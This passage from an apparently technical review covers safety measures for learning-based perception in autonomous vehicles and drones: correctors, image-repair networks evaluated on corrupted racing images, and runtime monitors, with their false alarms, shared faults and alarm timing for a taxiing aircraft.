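The choice of steering controller also seems to have affected the number of failures. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception and correction. The third controller may have tolerated a wrong candidate set better, or kept the car in states where the set was more accurate.

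*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested a similar method on a real quadcopter. The drone used a camera to find a landing pad, and most of the error came from a delay between its images and its position data. A network calculated a region that should contain the pad. If the region was too large, the drone flew to another position and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that used only its first estimate succeeded in one.

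The network's regions missed the true position 0.19 per cent of the time when the camera delay was the same as in training, and 11.05 per cent of the time when the delay was longer.

### Repairing the image

A corrector can also work on the image itself, as a normalising network does. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) placed a repair network in front of a racing controller that was trained only on clean images and did not change during the tests. They corrupted the simulated car's images with darkening, black and white speckles, rain, fog or snow. They trained each repair network on three of these corruptions and kept the other two for testing.

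The researchers trained the best repair network partly by penalising it when the controller produced different control inputs for a repaired image and its clean original. Over all the conditions, this network reduced the car's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre of the track from 2.05 to 1.39 m.

The benefit was smaller for corruptions that were not in the network's training data. The averages below, calculated from the published results, compare the original controller with the best type of repair network under both ways of dividing the corruptions.

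| Corruptions | Without repair | With repair | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on: darkness, speckles, rain | 2.38 m | 1.36 m | 43% |
| New: fog, snow | 1.70 m | 1.51 m | 11% |
| Trained on: darkness, speckles, fog | 2.09 m | 1.33 m | 36% |
| New: rain, snow | 2.19 m | 1.77 m | 19% |

Repair sometimes made driving worse. The original controller drove better in fog than on clean images, with errors of 1.14 m and 1.55 m. The second repair network raised the fog error to 1.34 m, even though that network had trained on fog. Another repair network, trained for a different controller, raised the overall error to 2.34 m, higher than with no repair. Engineers who replace the controller may therefore also have to retrain the repair network.

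Sobolewski and colleagues plan to add a detector so that the system repairs only corrupted images. The detector should examine the original image, because a repaired one may look normal even when the repair network has filled in the wrong road.

### Errors in the added part

Such a detector would be another network that can fail, and engineers might want a second monitor to check it. The network that Miao and colleagues added has the same problem. A safety filter need not contain a network, but it relies on an error bound that someone has to establish for the upstream network. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists ways monitors fail, including outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alarms.

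An imperfect monitor can greatly reduce undetected failures if its errors are independent of the network's. If perception fails dangerously once in 1,000 runs and the monitor misses one failure in 100, only one run in 100,000 has an undetected failure. But if both use the same camera, glare that makes the network fail may also make the monitor miss the failure, which removes most of this benefit. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault can also disable the fallback.

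False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks 25 images a second and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them raises a false alarm about every four seconds, which is too often for an aircraft to stop each time.

The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this means allowing time for sensing, computing and braking. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is heading towards the runway's edge at an angle of 20 degrees, moving at 5 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². It moves 2.1 m sideways while stopping. If the camera takes one picture a second, the aircraft may move another 1.7 m sideways before the monitor receives the image that reveals the problem. The alarm must therefore come at least 3.8 m from the edge. At half the speed, 1.4 m is enough, which is another reason to slow down when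 the estimates are doubtful.

The main reply to the regress is that a monitor can have a much simpler task than the network it checks. The taxiing network has to find the centreline in any light, while the satellite monitor only has to establish whether the aircraft would stop on the runway. The monitor needs no image recognition, and its position estimate can be off by a metre or two if the alarm threshold allows for that. Engineers can write down this requirement and test the monitor against it. The aircraft still needs the network because an estimate good enough to keep it on the runway may be too rough to keep it near the centreline.

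Cofer leaves open whether monitors and backups will always be easier to verify than the network. Ferreira and colleagues give an example where a simple monitor is not enough. A factory robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest object. A car that stopped for every object its laser detected would be almost unusable, so its monitor has to distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, which again requires learned perception. Ferreira and colleagues suggest limiting the monitor to states where a perception error would be dangerous, such as the speeds and distances at which a missed obstacle leads to a crash.
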